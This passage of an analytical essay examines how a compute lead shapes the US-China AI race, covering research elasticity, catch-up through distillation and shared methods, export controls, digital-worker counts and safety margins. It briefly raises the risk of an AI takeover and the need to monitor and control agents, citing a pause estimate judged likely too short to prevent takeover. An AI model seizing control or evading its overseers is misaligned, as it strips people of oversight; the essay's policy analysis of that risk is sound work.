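| 0.25 | 1.4 | 5 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 8 | 3.2 | 15 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 10 | 10 | 19 |

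If both developers' compute doubles every six months, a tenfold lead puts the faster one at most 20 months ahead, whatever the elasticity. After 20 months, the slower developer has as much compute as the faster one started with, so it could repeat the faster one's progress even if it had done nothing until then.

Gan assumed the value of one half and did not estimate it. There are good reasons to expect a value below one. Teams working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling the research effort less than doubles progress. Economists call this stepping on toes, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds it into its model of AI research. Chips also need researchers to decide what to run on them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include both effects. In the simplest version of their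 model, the pace of progress is proportional to:

(compute^γ × labour^(1−γ))^λ

The research elasticity is γ times λ, where the exponent γ is the weight of compute in research and λ is below one if researchers duplicate work. If both are 0.7, for example, the elasticity is 0.49. One half is therefore plausible, but so are values well above and below it.

Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily labs can replace chips with people, rather than estimating this exponent. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a lab buys many more chips per employee when chips get cheaper relative to wages, the two are good substitutes. Their measure of substitution was 2.58, and anything above one means labs can replace one with the other fairly easily. If so, a country with excellent researchers could make up for much of a chip shortage.

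Counting experiments instead of chips lowered the estimate to about zero, which means extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. As frontier models grow, a realistic test of a new method needs more compute. If the leader has ten times the chips but also trains models ten times as large, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than the follower. The leader does learn what works at a larger scale, though not ten times as fast.

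The two estimates support opposite conclusions, and the data can't show which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every firm's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Other evidence suggests that labs spend more on experiments than on final training runs.

### Does the advantage compound?

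Anthropic expects a compute advantage to compound, especially as AI does more of the research. A tenfold lead in compute would then grow into a larger lead in effective compute, provided the follower couldn't simply copy the leader's methods.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, research has two inputs, labour and experiments. While people supply the labour, buying more chips increases only the experiments. Once AI supplies the labour, doubling a lab's compute doubles both inputs, so the research elasticity rises from γ times λ to λ. With the example values, it rises from 0.49 to 0.7, and a tenfold compute lead makes research five times as fast instead of three. A follower could also no longer make up for its lack of chips by hiring more people, because the leader's AI workforce would far outnumber them.

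Faster research can widen the capability gap between two developers even if the time lag between them stays the same. In Gan's model, AI at the end of the race makes research ten times as productive as AI at the start does, so the first half of the capability scale takes 15 months and the second half takes three. If a second developer follows the same path six months behind the leader, the gap between them is a tenth of the scale six months after the leader starts, a fifth after 12 months, and about seven tenths after 18 months.

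AI already does much of the work at leading labs. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Researchers also say that AI multiplies their productivity, by about four in one survey and two in another, but METR (2026) notes that both reports urge great caution about such claims.

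If experiments remained scarce, even a true fourfold gain in researchers' productivity would speed up progress by only about a third, using the same example values (4^0.21 = 1.34). If extra thinking is useless without extra experiments, the gain would not speed up progress at all.

Progress has nevertheless sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published data on its models' loss in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, measured on OpenAI's own code. METR calculated from this data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, although scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. AI speeding up research could explain this, but so could better data or a few good ideas. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found an acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning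 models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The lead compounds only if the leader improves faster than its followers, so an acceleration at one American lab isn't enough to show compounding. Nobody has a comparable record of losses for DeepSeek or Moonshot, but followers seem to have accelerated too, since the best open-weight model was only three months behind on one index in early December.

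*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several shortages that could slow the cycle: human labour for the tasks AI can't yet do, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, high-quality data, and compute for training. A shortage of data or human labour helps the side with less compute, because it limits what extra chips can achieve. A shortage of compute slows everyone, but it slows that side more. The argument that a shortage of compute will prevent runaway self-improvement is therefore also a reason to think that a compute lead is valuable.

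Forecasters disagree widely about how fast research would go after full automation. The Redwood Research essay gives a median estimate of a millionfold gain in effective compute within a year, from better methods alone, if a lab went as fast as it could. Epoch AI's essay puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a year at about 15%, because it expects severe shortages of compute. At a millionfold a year, methods would improve tenfold every two months, so keeping discoveries secret for two months would help a developer as much as having ten times the chips.

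## Why followers stay close with less compute

When compute doubles every six months, a tenfold lead in chips puts the leader about 20 months ahead if each side has to discover everything for itself. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months. Much of the difference is probably due to diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and results to its followers. How long a lead lasts depends on which routes diffusion takes, because some are much easier to block than others.

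### Cheaper training helps everyone

It costs less every year to train a model of a given quality. In 2017, training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000, and by 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, build a simple model of what such savings do to competition. A system's performance *p* depends on the money *i* that its developer invests in training compute:

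p = f_a(f_h(i))

The inner function, f_h, converts dollars into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The outer function, f_a, converts those operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. Both improvements lower the cost of a given level of performance over time, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). They also increase the performance that a given budget buys, so the biggest spender reaches capabilities that nobody had before (the performance effect).

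Suppose a capability takes 100 units of effective compute, and three developers have fixed compute budgets that are worth 100, 10 and 0.1 units today. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the largest developer has the capability now, the middle one gets it after a year and the smallest after three. By then the largest has 1,000 times the effective compute that the capability needs. So a capability can spread to almost everyone while the largest developer keeps its lead.

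Pilz and colleagues note that the largest developers have raised their spending much faster than the rest and have stopped explaining their methods. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none about GPT-4 in 2023. Both changes should have made followers lag further behind, but the lag didn't grow between 2023 and 2025, so either the compute ratio stayed about the same or followers had other ways of getting the leader's results.

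### How fast the cost of catching up falls

A follower trying to match a capability the leader already has can skip many of the leader's failed experiments and use methods developed since the leader trained its model. It may also be able to train on the leader's outputs. Catch-up algorithmic progress measures the combined saving as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match an existing model's capability.

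To estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, analysts choose a score on a capability index and list the models that have reached it. They keep each model that used less compute than any before it, and fit a line through those models. For models released between March 2023 and September 2025, scores from Artificial Analysis give a median reduction of 16-fold a year and a weighted average across score levels of almost 60-fold. An older estimate for 2012 to 2023 was about threefold a year, but it covered only pretraining. Two Alibaba models make the larger figures believable. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, which is a rate of about 40-fold a year.

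The 60-fold figure is fragile, however. Results for single score levels range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. Because the method keeps only the models with the least compute, an underestimate of one model's training compute can set the whole trend. Progress can also look very fast if the first model to reach a score was huge and inefficient and the next was efficient. Critics suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had inflated the figure in this way, but leaving them out lowers the average only to 44-fold and doesn't change the median.

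Other objections are harder to test. Developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks, and many later models reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use. The estimates also leave out the compute used to train any stronger model whose outputs the follower used. This would mislead someone measuring progress at the frontier, but it is reasonable here because the follower doesn't have to supply that compute.

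The compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year, and 10- to 20-fold seems a fair central range for the annual drop, though the true rate could be much lower. At threefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, and no prospect of more, would need about 25 months to reach a fixed target. At 16-fold it would need ten months, and at 60-fold just under seven.

### Papers, people and proof that something works

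Published research doesn't obviously help followers more than leaders. DeepSeek has published efficient methods, including MLA, which saves memory, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. American labs can read those papers as easily as Chinese labs can. Since American labs now publish so little, open publication may help leaders more.

Researchers who change jobs take unpublished methods with them, and Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that this had become the main way for efficiency improvements to spread. These moves probably matter a great deal among American companies, which poach one another's staff, but between the United States and China they seem to favour the United States. Epoch AI finds that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that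 Chinese researchers also go to America for the compute.

Knowing that something is possible helps followers, because the leader has already taken the risk of finding out. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after the first had done it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Within months of OpenAI's o1, several other labs released reasoning models, some using several times less training compute.

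The saving could be large in principle. If a leader spends four fifths of its research compute on experiments and one fifth on the final run, a follower that skipped every experiment would need only a fifth of the leader's total. But MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final runs, so they evidently can't skip most experiments. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps improving. Epoch AI doubts that this kind of copying comes close to making up for a tenfold difference in compute.

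### Distillation, theft and open weights

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the most likely explanation for how followers close much of the gap. Training Qwen2.5 models on DeepSeek-R1's answers reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on a test of hard science questions and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Savings are smaller across broader sets of skills. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini is another example, since people comparing its answers with GPT-5's preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time.

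Distillation needs only a modest amount of data. Developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective.

If effective compute grows 40-fold a year, a threefold saving in compute equals about three and a half months of growth, and a sixfold saving equals nearly six. According to *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that summarises reporting by The Information, DeepSeek researchers put the lag at three to six months in internal discussions in October. They thought it could grow to nine if distillation became impossible, which implies that distillation saves them three to six months, a similar range. The two ranges agree partly by luck, because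 the 40-fold rate is very uncertain and already includes some gains from distillation.

Distillation can't put a follower ahead of the leader. The smaller the distilled model, the more of the original's abilities it loses, and it may do well on benchmarks but worse on everything else. Reasoning also takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which the follower has to do at its own expense. A leader can keep its best model private or restrict it to selected customers. According to the Chinese researchers Parekh cites, OpenAI and Anthropic now put a statistical fingerprint in their models' text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Anthropic points out that distilling a model well also takes a certain amount of compute, so a shortage of chips makes distillation less useful.

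Stealing a model's weights would eliminate the lag for that model in a day, provided the thief had the chips to run it. Pilz and colleagues warn that rival companies and governments may try this, but they don't estimate how often anyone succeeds. China has stayed several months behind year after year, which is evidence against repeated theft of the newest weights, unless the thieves kept them for secret use. Theft of methods would be much harder to detect, because from outside the results would look like good engineering.

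Open-weight releases also remove the lag immediately, but most of the best open-weight models now come from China, so these releases mainly help other followers. They can explain why several Chinese labs stay close to one another, but not how the best of them stays close to American labs that keep their weights secret.

Epoch AI concludes that all these routes together probably don't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, though it says its evidence is limited and another breakthrough like reasoning models could change the result. Its best guess is that the lag has stayed steady because the overall compute ratio between leaders and followers hasn't changed much. It has little data on total compute budgets, and the training runs it can compare fit this explanation only loosely.

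### Chip controls as an experiment

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. This is the closest thing we have to an experiment on what happens when a follower loses access to compute. By Epoch AI's measure, China's lag behind the United States in AI capability peaked at 14 months in May 2024 and was down to about eight months at the end of 2025, though it should have grown if the loss of compute mattered.

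That is weak evidence against the controls, because China never lost access to American chips. Its firms bought Nvidia's slower export versions, smuggled better chips and rented others abroad. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, including 2.7 million of the slower Nvidia versions. In 2025, IFP objected to orders from three Chinese firms for more than 1.3 million H20s, one of those slower versions, worth over $16 billion. The rules also kept changing. Tang and Tran (2026) judge in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the later decision to allow H200 sales helped Chinese developers make up for their chip shortage in the short term.

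The experiment also has no control group, so nobody knows how close Chinese labs would have come with unlimited chips. They might have caught up. Money is another possible cause of the compute shortage. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the shortage to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted by IFP, said his company's problem was the chip bans rather than money, but few Chinese start-ups have a parent as rich as DeepSeek's. Part of the shortage is also the Chinese government's choice, since Parekh reports that it has been blocking imports from Nvidia and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips.

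### DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, came within months of o1 with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had been buying chips for years, though people often cite R1 as proof that chip controls don't work. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* traces High-Flyer's stock from a single chip to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, after which it built two data centres for roughly $180 million. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many chips.

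DeepSeek's R1 is still the best evidence of Chinese engineering skill. Epoch AI notes that a chip shortage gives a lab good reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, while a leader may prefer proven methods because it loses much more when a training run fails.

Zhipu AI (Z.ai), which makes the GLM-5 models, spends a small fraction of what Anthropic spends on compute. Yet in June 2026 its GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model works through programming tasks on its own. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed US models in performance by 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year.

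Yet in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall. A model can lead in one valuable skill and still trail overall, which fits the evidence that distillation saves far more compute on narrow skills than on broad ones. Zhipu's chief, Tang Jie, had suggested by April that the gap between the US and China might actually be widening.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is weaker evidence that a developer can do without American chips. By Parekh's account, Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and those chips were vital to training K3. Counting only the chips inside China would therefore make the training look much more efficient than it was. Anthropic has also accused Moonshot of distilling Claude.

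### Is the lag widening?

On 9 October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. By the end of November, however, reports described a slowdown in Chinese AI development. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports delays to flagship models at Z.ai and DeepSeek. Tencent has also postponed its next model, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028.

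The apparent reversal in test scores may partly reflect a change in the tests. In *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why American models have pulled ahead again"), 祁 (2026) cites the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where no Chinese model is in the top ten and Kimi K3.1 Pro is twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The same Kimi model ranked fourth on the old version of the index, before Artificial Analysis added harder reasoning, real software engineering and more private questions in late October. 祁 thinks the new tests reveal weaknesses that the old ones missed. That is plausible, but it would mean the gap was already there when newspapers were reporting record lows. On another Artificial Analysis index, Raschka found Kimi only three months behind on 3 December.

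The new rule on rented chips can't have caused much of this yet. It took effect on 19 November, and existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence. Any model Chinese labs had released by early December had finished training before then. OpenAI and Anthropic's campaign against distillation began in September, so it could already have had some effect. Companies that are behind schedule also have an obvious reason to blame Washington.

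The forecasts are more worrying for China than the measurements so far. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its computing access abroad. If each new model comes out two months behind the leader and falls another month behind every month until the next release, moving from six-month to 12-month gaps raises the average lag from five months to eight. China's overall lag would grow by less if other Chinese labs released models in between.

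### Telling the explanations apart

China's small lag has at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Followers copy the leader | The lag grows when distillation gets harder, even for labs with plenty of chips |
| Followers have better engineers | Chinese models beat American ones of equal training compute on private tests, and the lag stays small without distillation |
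| Leaders use their compute for other things | The lag shrinks when leaders move chips from training to customers, and grows when they move them back |
| The chip controls take years to work | The lag grows gradually as training runs outgrow China's supply of chips |

Copying and shared methods could explain most of why China lags the United States by less than its compute disadvantage would suggest, even if Chinese developers have no special skill. Shared methods alone could cut the lead from a tenfold compute advantage from 20 months to about seven and a half, and copying through distillation could cut it by a few more months. Better engineering is more necessary to explain how individual labs stay close, such as Zhipu, whose compute disadvantage against the largest American labs is well over tenfold.

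Leaders use a lot of their compute for things other than research, mainly serving users. But Chinese companies seem to use at least as large a share of theirs that way, so the leaders' advantage in research compute is no smaller than their advantage in total compute. For differences in how labs use compute to explain why followers stay close, American labs would have to be spending their research compute on projects that haven't yet produced better public models.

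CSIS argues that export controls on chips have a delayed effect. GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips to train, and by 2030 a frontier model may take millions. For a country with 4.6 million chips, a training run on 100,000 would use about 2% of the supply, but a run on two million would use more than 40%. On this view, the controls seemed to fail because frontier training was still small enough for China to keep up by concentrating the chips it had.

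A freeze in China's compute would quickly lengthen its lag behind the United States. Suppose China starts with a tenth of America's compute and gets no more, American compute grows fourfold a year, and methods improve tenfold a year for both. After a year, China has the effective compute that America had at the start, so the lag has grown from seven and a half months to 12. Losing distillation as well could add another three to six months. The lag would then fall within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic, which favours these restrictions, thinks the United States could secure by restricting both compute and distillation. A complete freeze is unlikely, since Huawei is making more chips, and experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the restrictions to strengthen Beijing's incentive to develop its own.

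The two restrictions of late 2026 are a better experiment than the 2022 controls because they began at different times and affect companies differently. The campaign against distillation began in September and affects any lab that relied on American models' outputs. The rule on rented chips starts to affect existing data centres in mid-February 2027, and will hurt Moonshot far more than a company with its own chips in China. If all the Chinese labs fall further behind in early 2027, the loss of distillation is the more likely cause. If Moonshot later falls behind its Chinese rivals while they keep pace with the Americans, the more likely cause is the loss of chips. If neither happens, and smuggling or disguised rentals haven't made up the loss, Chinese engineering deserves more credit than most American accounts give it.

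## What a compute lead buys besides the best model

Even if Chinese developers closed the remaining gap between their best model and the best American one, the United States would still have many more chips, so it could run many more copies of its model at once. A compute lead can therefore let a country do more work with AI as well as build a better model, and the advantage in work remains after followers build an equally good model.

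### From chips to workers

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* measures this work by dividing the number of tokens a company's models produce in a day by the number a model needs to do one person's daily work. OpenAI was using about 480,000 H100-equivalents to run models, which produced roughly 19 trillion tokens a day. Software tasks that take a person an hour took GPT-5 100,000 to a million tokens, so an eight-hour day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million. That gives 2.4 to 24 million digital workers. A second method, based on how fast people think, gives 80 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. This estimate covers only the tasks that GPT-5 could do.

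Suppose two rivals have equally good models, but one has 900,000 H100-equivalents to run them and the other has 100,000. At Epoch AI's central estimate of about 15 digital workers per H100-equivalent, the first has 13 million and the second has 1.5 million. At the bottom of the interval, they have 750,000 and 83,000. The ratio is nine in both cases because any error in the conversion changes both numbers by the same factor.

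The ratio does change if one side's model needs less compute to do the same work. If the follower's model needed a third as much, the follower would have 4.4 million workers and the ratio would fall to three. Chinese labs have worked hard on this. In his testimony to Congress, Chan (2026) describes DeepSeek's method for reducing the computation and memory a model uses when it refers back to earlier text, and a Moonshot model that runs on 4-bit numbers, which are very imprecise and so take less compute. American labs pursue similar savings, so it isn't clear how much of an advantage this gives China.

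### The argument from quantity

Lennart Heim, who studies compute and AI policy, argued in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that Americans were paying too much attention to benchmark scores. He compared compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many of them or try out many new products at once. China can concentrate enough chips on one project to train a competitive model, but its smaller total supply of compute limits how many developers can work at the frontier and how widely they can deploy their models. Heim estimated that the United States had about ten times as much compute and could therefore run about ten times as many "virtual employees", in fields from drug discovery to AI research.

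Heim expected China to match American models during 2025, but Chinese models were still about eight months behind on Epoch AI's index at the end of that year. This doesn't weaken his argument, which is about the advantage that would remain even if the models were equal.

Parrack applies the same reasoning to defence, arguing that with nine times as many AI workers as China, the United States could assign several defenders to each Chinese attacker and still have more workers than China for everything else. For example, if China used half its workers for attacks, the United States could assign three defenders to each attacker and still have 15 times as many workers as China for other tasks.

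He also calculates that the lead in deployed AI could be more than ninefold. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If each puts half a unit into research, China has 0.5 units left for running models and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. This assumes that only one American lab matches China's research spending. If four competing American labs each spent half a unit, the United States would have seven units left, 14 times as much as China.

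### Work that divides and work that doesn't

These arguments depend on nine times as many workers doing nine times as much work, which is roughly true when the tasks are separate. A company that answers customers' questions with AI can answer nine times as many, if it has enough customers, because no conversation has to wait for another.

A single large task is different. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the time that *n* workers need compared with one. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training AI agents through collective rewards, applies it to teams of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps:

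time = (1 − p) + p/n

Here *p* is the share of the work that the agents can divide among themselves. The rest takes the same time however many agents there are. If they can divide 90% of a task, no team can finish it more than ten times as fast as one agent.

Some problems can't be split up, but many agents can attempt them independently. A hard proof may be one of these, since only one agent needs to succeed. The table compares 100 agents with 900 on each kind of work, ignoring coordination overhead.

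| Work | 100 agents | 900 agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks of one day each, finished in a day | 100 | 900 | 9 |
| Speed on one task, 99% divisible | 50 times one agent | 90 times one agent | 1.8 |
| Speed on one task, 90% divisible | 9.2 times one agent | 9.9 times one agent | 1.1 |
| Chance of a proof, if each attempt has a 0.1% chance | 10% | 59% | 6.2 |
| Chance of a proof, if each attempt has a 1% chance | 63% | 99.99% | 1.6 |

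A larger workforce helps most with proofs that the model finds only rarely, and doesn't help with proofs it can't find at all. The last two rows exaggerate the benefit, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Coordination reduces the gains further. Suppose each agent spends 1% of its time on every colleague it communicates with. If everyone communicates with everyone, a team of 51 spends half its time communicating and a team of 101 spends all of it. If agents report through a hierarchy instead, they spend less than 2% of their time communicating on average, however large the team, according to the formula in *Avalon-M1*. In a code review example from *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), 80% of the work can be divided among agents and coordination wastes a fifth of their effort. Going from two agents to four makes the review 55% faster, but going from eight to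 16 makes it only 24% faster.

Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent also depends on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same total compute. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than one agent. On a planning task whose steps depend on one another, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse. These results measure the effect of splitting a fixed amount of compute. A country with nine times the compute could give the planning task to one agent and use the rest of its compute elsewhere.

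In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of one to 32 agents build the same web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but the total per application kept rising as teams grew. The experiment didn't test whether larger teams built better applications.

Agents also need people's attention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays from agents for every workday from a person. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than agent use. Nine times as many agents would require many more supervisors unless each agent needed less help.

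### Finding flaws and fixing them

Software security is a good test of Parrack's argument about defence because the search for flaws can be divided almost perfectly among agents, which can examine different programs, or different parts of one program, at the same time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Checking, reporting and fixing the flaws had become the slow part.

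According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Anthropic had reported 1,596 of the flaws to the maintainers of open-source software by 22 May, and they had confirmed fixes for only 97, or 6%. The project was about six weeks old, so many maintainers had had little time, but the problem persisted. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than twice the total for 2025. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to install fixes. A series of outages in November, at organisations including JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, suggested that rushed fixes were breaking systems.

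Having several AI defenders for every attacker is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because even if the defenders find every flaw first, an attacker needs only one that nobody has fixed. AI can write the fixes too, but someone still has to check that a fix won't shut down a bank's payment system, for example. More compute would help most if companies used it to test fixes and could install them quickly.

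Military work has similar limits. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, argues in *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (The Cipher Brief) that once models are good enough, advantage depends on how quickly a military deploys them, whether the models can use operational data, and how well they connect to its command systems. Thousands of agents can prepare options for a commander, but the commander still has to choose one.

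A shortage of electricity can leave chips idle. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay in opening costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, and finds that how soon it gets power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. Chan points out that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. About 80% of that was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their full capacity, and Chinese chips use more electricity for the same computation. Even so, China is less likely than the United States to have chips waiting for power.

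### Is critical mass enough?

Barath Harithas, in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for at least one lab to match the best American models, however much more compute the United States has in total. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, in which a few hundred warheads that would survive an attack can deter a country with thousands, because a few hundred are enough to do unacceptable damage.

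The comparison with nuclear arsenals works for dangers that require only one success. A rival that can design a weapon or break into a power grid doesn't need nine teams that can do it. The comparison works less well for most economic activity, because each additional task needs more compute. It also works less well for deterrence. A nuclear arsenal deters by threatening retaliation, but having a model equal to the leader's doesn't by itself stop the leader from running nine times as many copies.

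Harithas and Heim are answering different questions. Harithas asks whether China can train a frontier model, at least until training runs outgrow its chip supply, and Heim accepts that it can.

Extra workers could still add little once a lab has a critical mass of them. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the frontier labs at around 10,000. The smaller rival in the example above, with 1.5 million digital workers, would have 150 times that number if its model could do AI research. The larger rival's additional 11.5 million might make little difference if both sides were waiting for experimental results. Its compute would then be more useful for running those experiments than for running more researchers.

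### Faster adoption

Chan objects that China is running "several different AI races". He says Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and the use of AI in factories, vehicles and robots than about being first to build human-level AI. If everything depended on that and on compute, he says, the United States would have the decisive advantage. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* also finds that China is concentrating on deployment, and attributes this partly to China's constraints.

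Adoption matters because a country benefits only from the AI work it puts to use. As a hypothetical example, if the US had nine times as many AI workers as China, but American companies made good use of 20% of theirs and Chinese companies made good use of 60%, the effective US lead would shrink to threefold. To cancel the ninefold lead completely, China would have to use its AI workers nine times as well as the US does.

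Nobody has measured that difference. Chan's evidence is that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. He also notes that Unitree, a Chinese company, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A downloaded model may be used heavily or not at all, and American companies earn far more from their models. But revenue understates the use of models that people can download for free.

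Adoption may also improve the models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a cycle in which wide use leads to further development, which leads to wider use. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Qwen models on Hugging Face.

Much of this work doesn't depend on Chinese chips. Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) point out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American-owned data centres rent capacity to companies that run Chinese models for customers around the world. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. The November rule against renting chips to Chinese companies doesn't stop this business.

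The country that owns the chips, the country that made the model and the country that benefits from the work can all be different. When an American company runs DeepSeek's model on American chips, the American economy benefits from the work, while DeepSeek gets wider adoption and perhaps some revenue. Heim's count of AI workers is therefore a better guide to what the American economy can do than to how well American developers will compete. This also matters for safety, because some of the extra American computing power runs models that American labs didn't train or test.

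### Where compute for safety would come from

A leader could use its extra compute to test models, monitor agents, study how to control them and strengthen other people's software. But it would have to take most of that compute from other uses. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* considers a shortage in which the price of using the best models rises and ordinary users move to smaller ones. A lab that set aside capacity for safety work during such a shortage would be turning away customers willing to pay for that capacity.

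Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate the choice with an invented lab. It spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable, 19% on customers, 4% on systems that screen for misuse, and 4% on research that doesn't increase capabilities, such as safety research. Another 7% is idle. In their alternative, capability research falls to 19%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises to 51%, while screening and non-capability research rise to 11% each. IFP similarly proposes giving developers incentives to move compute and staff to other goals, such as wider use of existing models, if automated AI research becomes too dangerous. Taking compute from capability research can thus slow the development of more powerful models without adding much to safety research.

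Some kinds of safety work are also easier to split into parallel tasks than others. A lab with nine times the compute can run nine times as many tests or monitor nine times as many agents, but understanding why a model misbehaves may not go nine times faster. If copies of one model do the research, they may share the flaw they are looking for.

Without a rule that assigns freed compute to safety, a company can use it to train other models, as OpenAI did in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of possible critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of chips it allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Reinforcement learning on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

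## How much time for safety a lead contains

A developer that moves chips from capability research to safety gives its followers a chance to catch up. Whether it can finish the safety work first depends on the safety margin. For a leader that stops improving its models altogether, the margin is:

safety margin = catch-up time − time the safety work needs

Published estimates of the American lead, such as Dan Wang's six to nine months in Freedom Frequency, measure the lag while both sides are advancing. Until a leader stops, nobody can observe how long the other side would take to catch up, so analysts have to estimate that time with a model.

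A 24-month lead, the most that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure, would be too short if the leader needed three years to learn how to control its next models. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place. A pause too short for the technical work can therefore still be useful if a treaty takes less time.

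### A leader that stops and a follower that doesn't

Gan, an economist, models what happens after the leader stops. His capability scale runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances at the speed:

dF/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F)/φ(0) + δ(L − F)

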